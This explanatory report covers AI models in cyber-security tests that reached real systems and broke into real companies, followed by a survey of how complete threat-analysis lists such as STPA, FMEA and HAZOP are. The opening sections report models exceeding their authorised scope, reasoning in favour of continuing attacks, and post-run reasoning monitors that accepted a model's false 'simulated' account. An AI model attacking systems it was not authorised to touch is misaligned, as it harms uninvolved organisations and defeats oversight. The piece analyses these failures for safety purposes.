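| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

Meta confirmed a similar case in August. In a statement carried by The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving one of its models internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the company's internal systems. Meta declined to give NPR (2026) further details.

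Willison (2026) quotes a press report that Google confirmed its Gemini model broke into three companies in May, while Irregular, the same supplier, was running a test.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, which it says affected several customers. The scenario's fictional company name turned out to match a real web address. But Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents, so the name cannot explain them all. Their common cause is the open connection. Woodward, a critic quoted by The Record, objected that a shared root cause does not turn several incidents into one.

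### Why nobody noticed

Anthropic wrongly assumed that the test network had no route to the internet. It concedes that checking every route before the tests, or monitoring the logs during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It began looking only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either.

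Irregular gives several reasons why the break-ins were hard to find. Customers usually want results within two or three days. Simulated attacks fill the logs with suspicious activity, so ordinary security software also flags legitimate test behaviour. The break-ins occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Irregular had also checked whether the fictional name belonged to anyone, but missed a little-known website.

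If one record in 10,000 contained a case, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Checking directly whether the machines can reach the internet takes much less work. Before each test, a script on every machine could try to reach an outside address and cancel the test if it succeeded. Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic. For those, the script would have to compare the open connections with a list of permitted ones.

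### How much the models contributed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had been misinformed. It has since partly withdrawn that view. Its later assessment identifies two problems in the models themselves: biased reasoning, in which they interpret evidence in favour of continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete the task.

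Anthropic restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and changed the information they received. When Anthropic gave clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, and continued much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model may have stopped by chance, since it continued in most of the repeated runs.

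In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The models correctly described the setting as a simulation before acting, so these rates may not reflect how they would behave on the real internet.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* interprets the four incidents as a problem in the supply of tests rather than four separate model failures. The open connection explains why so many models reached real systems, and Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred without it. However, behaviour still differed in experiments that held the false description fixed, so the models' training also matters. OpenAI has reported that its training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, according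 to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It notified the affected organisations, later searched 481 million records, and found no other cases as severe. Outside testing companies must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they may run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic has also added a test in which the challenge has no permitted solution, to see whether a model will look for one elsewhere. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate.

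Irregular disabled the affected test. It plans to document each test's assumptions with its customers and to recheck fictional names before every run, because someone can register a new website at any time. Meta said it was investigating.

As part of its response, Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning described the targets as simulated and the monitors accepted this. The same false account would have caused both the model's judgement and the safeguard to fail, which makes this a common-cause failure. Monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught such behaviour.

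### When a reliable agent is less safe

The incidents combined all three classes of threat. The live connection was an environmental threat, because the surroundings differed from what Anthropic had assumed. If the agreed design called for a closed network, a technical fault caused the connection. If the two companies never wrote down whether the network should be closed, that omission was a design fault. Anthropic's prompts did not state which systems the models were allowed to attack, which was also a design fault. Correcting any one of these might have prevented some of the damage, because an attack on a real company required both an open connection and a model that mistook the company for a permitted target.

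A wrong description can also make a competent agent more harmful to its users in ordinary work. Suppose a company asks an agent to clear out a test database every night, and an administrator accidentally connects the agent to the live database. An agent that often gives up after an error might leave the customers' records alone, while a more reliable one would find another way in and delete them all.

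The expected number of such accidents is roughly

runs × share with a wrong description × chance of completing the task × chance of not stopping.

If 10 out of 10,000 runs have a wrong description (all figures here are invented), an agent that completes 10% of its tasks and never questions them will cause about one accident. An agent that completes 80% will cause about eight. If the second agent also recognises the mistake and stops nine times out of ten, it will cause about 0.8 accidents. Greater ability therefore makes an agent safer only if its detection of wrong descriptions improves enough to compensate, and the evidence from Anthropic's models on that point is mixed.

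| Column | A tool returns a wrong value | A test network is open |
|---|---|---|
| Class and point of entry | Technical fault; tool | Environmental threat, usually from a technical or design fault; surroundings |
| Assumption it breaks | A result in the right format is correct | Everything the agent can reach belongs to the test |
| Trigger | The agent calls the tool | The agent looks for its target outside the test |
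| Error | A false fact enters the agent's notes | The agent treats a real company as part of the exercise |
| Failure, and any signal of it | A wrong answer or action; no warning | A break-in; signs scattered through very long logs |
| Consequence for reliability | The task looks complete but is not | Invalid test results |
| Hazard and consequence for safety | Depends on the task; a wrong payment or deletion | Stolen or deleted data at organisations that never agreed to the test |
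| Safeguards, and what could defeat them together | Second source and independent checker; useless if both use the same faulty tool | Connection check and monitor; fail if both rely on the same wrong list of permitted systems |
| Severity and likelihood | From trivial to serious; measurable by fault injection | Serious; fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations |

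## How complete threat lists are, according to experiments

A team that draws up a threat register can overlook a threat, just as Irregular overlooked the website with its fictional company's name, and the finished register won't show that anything is missing. Researchers have looked for such omissions by comparing the lists that different people, methods and language models produce for the same system.

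### Different analysts and different methods

The most direct test is to have several analysts separately apply the same method to the same system and compare their results. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) calls agreement between such results repeatability. It does not run the test, but it notes that STPA starts from a diagram of who controls what, which depends on the analyst's perspective. For the speed-sign car, one analyst might include the garage that refits the camera and then ask what happens if the garage skips the realignment, while another might leave the garage out and never consider this.

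There is more evidence on how methods differ, though much of it comes from conventional engineering. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning. The students had to derive safety requirements for the software.

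| Average over the three systems | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of requirement covered | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Share of all requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Minutes needed | 116 | 94 | 88 |

No method covered every type. The shares in the second row add up to 100%, so they show which method produced the longest lists but not how far the lists overlapped. STPA's lead over FMEA shrinks to about 10% when measured in requirements per minute. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took their types of requirement partly from a book by Leveson, who developed STPA, which may have favoured her method. The students had little experience of safety analysis and two hours for each task, so experts might get different results.

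*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* reports that ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards that its extension, DeepSTPA, found. DeepSTPA took longer, and the researchers were testing their own method.

Studies of the Radiation Planning Assistant offer more detailed evidence. This software uses AI to outline organs and other structures on a patient's scan and to draft a radiotherapy plan. Experts first applied FMEA to one type of treatment and found 68 ways it could fail. A later analysis of the wider process found 290, of which 126 were specific to automation. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026), specialists then searched for more with the help of four language models and found another 79. One was that the software might draw worse outlines for some ethnic groups.

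Most of the 79 threats seem minor. The experts gave them an average risk score of 36, and only three exceeded 125, the earlier study's threshold for high risk. All three involved confusion about who checks the software's work. In the highest-scoring one, staff skip a check because they assume that the software or a colleague has already done it. The earlier list included a skipped check, but attributed it to too much trust in automation. Nair and colleagues count the new one separately because it comes from unclear responsibilities. An analyst who treated them as the same threat would conclude that the earlier team had missed two serious threats instead of three.

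Real incidents are a better test of whether a method finds the threats that matter, because the set of incidents does not depend on any method. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers applied STPA part-time for five months to the reliability of a service. They found defects and judged that an earlier analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging for such a small effort, but they made the judgement in hindsight, and it does not show how many other incidents the analysis would not have prevented.

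### Language models as analysts

If a language model could draft a register in minutes, a team could analyse far more systems. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this for STPA by giving ChatGPT two systems that people had already analysed: an automatic emergency brake for cars and a system that adjusts electricity demand. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built an STPA tool from language models and had it analyse its own design.

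In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested another method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, a team goes through a design section by section, using guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to ask how flow, pressure or temperature could depart from what the designers intended. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the chemical industry began to use the method widely after the Flixborough disaster, which killed 28 people.

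| Experiment | System and models | Reference list | Share found | False entries | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Emergency brake; ChatGPT | Four unsafe braking actions from an earlier human STPA | Two of four after a single request; all four when people led it through the steps | Some; on the electricity system, a prompt written for STPA cut their share by 9 percentage points | For the best results, experts checked the answer at every step |
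| Tetteh and colleagues | The STPA tool itself; Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Sonnet 4 | 29 principles from an STPA of such tools | 26 of 29; a weaker pair of models found 15 | Not part of the score | Engineers review the draft and decide about failed checks |
| Nair and colleagues | Radiotherapy planner; ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others | Two earlier FMEAs by experts | Unknown; 79 entries were new | 44 of 190, plus 67 duplicates | Experts wrote the prompts, reviewed every entry and scored the new ones |
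| Lee and colleagues | Process plant; GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini | A HAZOP worksheet by experts | Similarity score above 86% | 63% to 81% of scenarios | None during the test; someone must then remove the invalid scenarios |

All four reference lists came from the method under test. If STPA tends to overlook a certain kind of threat, a human STPA will probably miss it too, and a model that misses it will not score lower. A short list is also easier to match in full. When Qi and colleagues guided ChatGPT step by step, it found everything on the human list and more, but the list for the braking command had only four entries.

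The result from Tetteh and colleagues is the most circular. They derived the principles by applying STPA to tools like their own, included them in the models' instructions, and then had a program search the analysis for matching words, so a model could score well by repeating its instructions. Repetition probably doesn't explain the whole result, because in a separate test the models raised the most hazards specific to AI tools when they had no principles to follow. But when a language model judged the same texts, it agreed only weakly with the word search (0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Tetteh and colleagues also report that an earlier jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings.

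Lee and colleagues' results show that a worksheet's similarity to an expert one can be misleading. The models' worksheets closely resembled the experts' worksheet, but had roughly two to four invalid scenarios for every valid one. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34 per worksheet, of which only 6 to 13 would be valid at the rates in the table. The models also relied heavily on procedural safeguards, such as instructions to staff, so someone would have to add more of the other kinds.

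*AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026) tested language models on FMEA using diagrams of automotive systems, and compared their results with answers that experts had validated. The models were 92% accurate at extracting signals and sorting components, and 70% to 90% accurate at rating severity, occurrence and detection. These figures do not measure completeness, because a model can read a diagram correctly and still leave out a fatal failure. The models also could not reliably suggest new ways to detect failures, and people still had to check the drafts.

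Ratings from language models need particular care. In the radiotherapy study, the models gave the 79 new threats an average risk score of 110, about three times the experts' 36, mainly because they rated severity and difficulty of detection much higher. A team that accepted the models' scores would have treated many more threats as urgent.

Other trials also found that models need supervision. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and colleagues, 2025) found weaknesses in the analyses that ChatGPT and Gemini produced on their own. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier evaluations in which at most about half of the models' output was correct. Many of the models in these experiments are now old, and Tetteh and colleagues' stronger pair did much better than the weaker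 pair, so current models may well make fewer mistakes. It is harder to establish whether they also overlook fewer threats, because researchers using a reference list can only check for threats that someone has already identified.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Two separate lists make it possible to estimate how many threats are on neither. Suppose one team finds 40 threats and another finds 30, and 20 of them appear on both lists. Together they have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40 threats, which is half. If it also found half of all the threats there are, then its 30 threats are half of the total, and the total is

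40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

By this estimate, there are ten threats that neither team found. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and count the marked fish in the next catch. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total anywhere between about 50 and 70.

The calculation assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a threat the first team found than one it missed. In practice, some threats are easier for everyone to see than others. Suppose the system has another 30 threats that neither team can find because both worked from the same incomplete diagram. The true total is then 90 and the teams have missed 40, but their lists are unchanged, so the estimate is still 60.

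In general, let a and b be the chances that the first and second team find a given threat, with averages ā and b̄ over all N threats. If the teams work separately, the estimate will be roughly

N × āb̄ / (āb̄ + cov(a, b)),

where the covariance, cov(a, b), is positive if the threats that are easy for one team also tend to be easy for the other. A positive covariance makes the estimate too low. In the example, ā is 40/90, b̄ is 30/90 and the covariance is about 0.074, which gives 60 instead of 90.

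The estimate can also be too high. If one team uses FMEA and the other STPA, they may share few threats because each method finds threats that the other tends to miss. With five shared threats, the formula gives 40 × 30 / 5 = 240. False entries also raise the estimate. If ten of the first team's 40 threats are not real and the second team did not list them, the estimate should be 30 × 30 / 20 = 45, not 60.

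Someone also has to decide which entries are the same, as with the two skipped checks in the radiotherapy study. If a stricter analyst accepts only 12 of the 20 matches, the teams have 58 threats between them and the estimated total rises to 100. Tetteh and colleagues had this problem when comparing lists from different models. Their first program matched entries by identifier, so it reported complete disagreement even where two models had used different names for the same component. A later version compared the words in each entry. For several kinds of entry, comparing meanings instead raised the share of the list that matched by 43 to 61 percentage points.

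If both teams were language models, the estimate would probably be too low, because the models have learned from much of the same text. Qi and colleagues divide risks by whether human analysts know them and whether language models do. Risks that neither knows would not appear on a human's list or a model's, so comparing the two lists can't show how many there are. If the estimate is far above the number of threats found, the team should keep looking, but an estimate close to that number does not show that the list is nearly complete.

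### Long lists and false assurance

The number of rows in a threat list depends largely on how finely the analysts divided the system. A long list can make a system look safer than it is, because a manager who sees 300 rows may assume that the analysts have thought of everything. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. Reviewing each scenario for ten minutes would take more than 50 hours, and the important ones may get no more attention than the rest.

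A threat list can still be incomplete when every row is filled in. Tetteh and colleagues' tool creates a space for each combination of a control action and a way it can be unsafe, and the model has to fill the space or explain why it does not apply. This prevents an analyst from forgetting a combination, but a control action missing from the diagram gets no space. An analyst who drew one Waymo car and one remote assistant could have filled every space without considering hundreds of cars requesting help at once. Listing a threat also does not remove it. Uber knew before the Tempe crash that people crossed the street outside crosswalks.

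Tetteh and colleagues require every analysis to state that it is incomplete. That is honest, but readers can easily skip a sentence that appears in every report. Naming what the analysis left out, such as "faults in the mobile network" or "more than one car at a time", would help more, because a reader could then ask someone to examine it.

Defenders of threat lists reply that a team should treat its list as a starting point and revise it as incidents and monitoring reveal new threats. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021) did this in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, which studied a British radiotherapy service that treats about 350 lung cancer patients a year. A team of seven identified 36 ways the treatment could go wrong. The researchers then compared these with two years of reported incidents and used both sources for the final analysis.

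Revising a threat list works best for frequent, visible threats. If a fault causes an accident once every ten years on average, two years of records have only about an 18% chance of including one. If staff report only half of such events, the chance falls to about 10%. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* notes that under-reporting is common and that incident systems deal with risks only after they have occurred. Silent faults are even harder to catch this way, because nobody reports a wrong answer that looks right. Later revision is therefore a convincing answer to incomplete lists for a speed-sign reader that often brakes for the wrong sign, but a much weaker one for a rare failure that kills someone the first time it happens. A team has to search for such rare failures before release, even though it can't know how many it has missed.

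### How often anyone does the analysis

Many teams do not make a list at all. Hong and colleagues write that developers of products that use machine learning seldom try to anticipate hazards, and rarely adopt FMEA or STPA outside traditional safety-critical fields. They attribute this to the time the methods take and to software developers' lack of safety expertise. Their paper argues for wider use of hazard analysis but does not count how many teams use it.

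Even people who want to try this kind of analysis may not carry it out. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports on a trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, where staff proposed 19 topics for FMEA in six months and completed eight. Seven of the others failed because the participants had no time, three because the person in charge thought the analysis unnecessary, and one because the unit was interested but found no suitable process. Of the eight completed analyses, four concerned new processes, three concerned recent changes, and only one followed a reported adverse event.

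These were hospital processes that did not necessarily have learned components, and one trial cannot establish a general rate. But the radiotherapy toolkit paper also describes the use of such methods in health care as limited and uneven, and lists time, staffing and expertise among the obstacles. Language models can reduce the time it takes to write a first draft, but they help much less when a ward's doctors and nurses cannot find an hour to meet, because the staff have to decide which entries are real.
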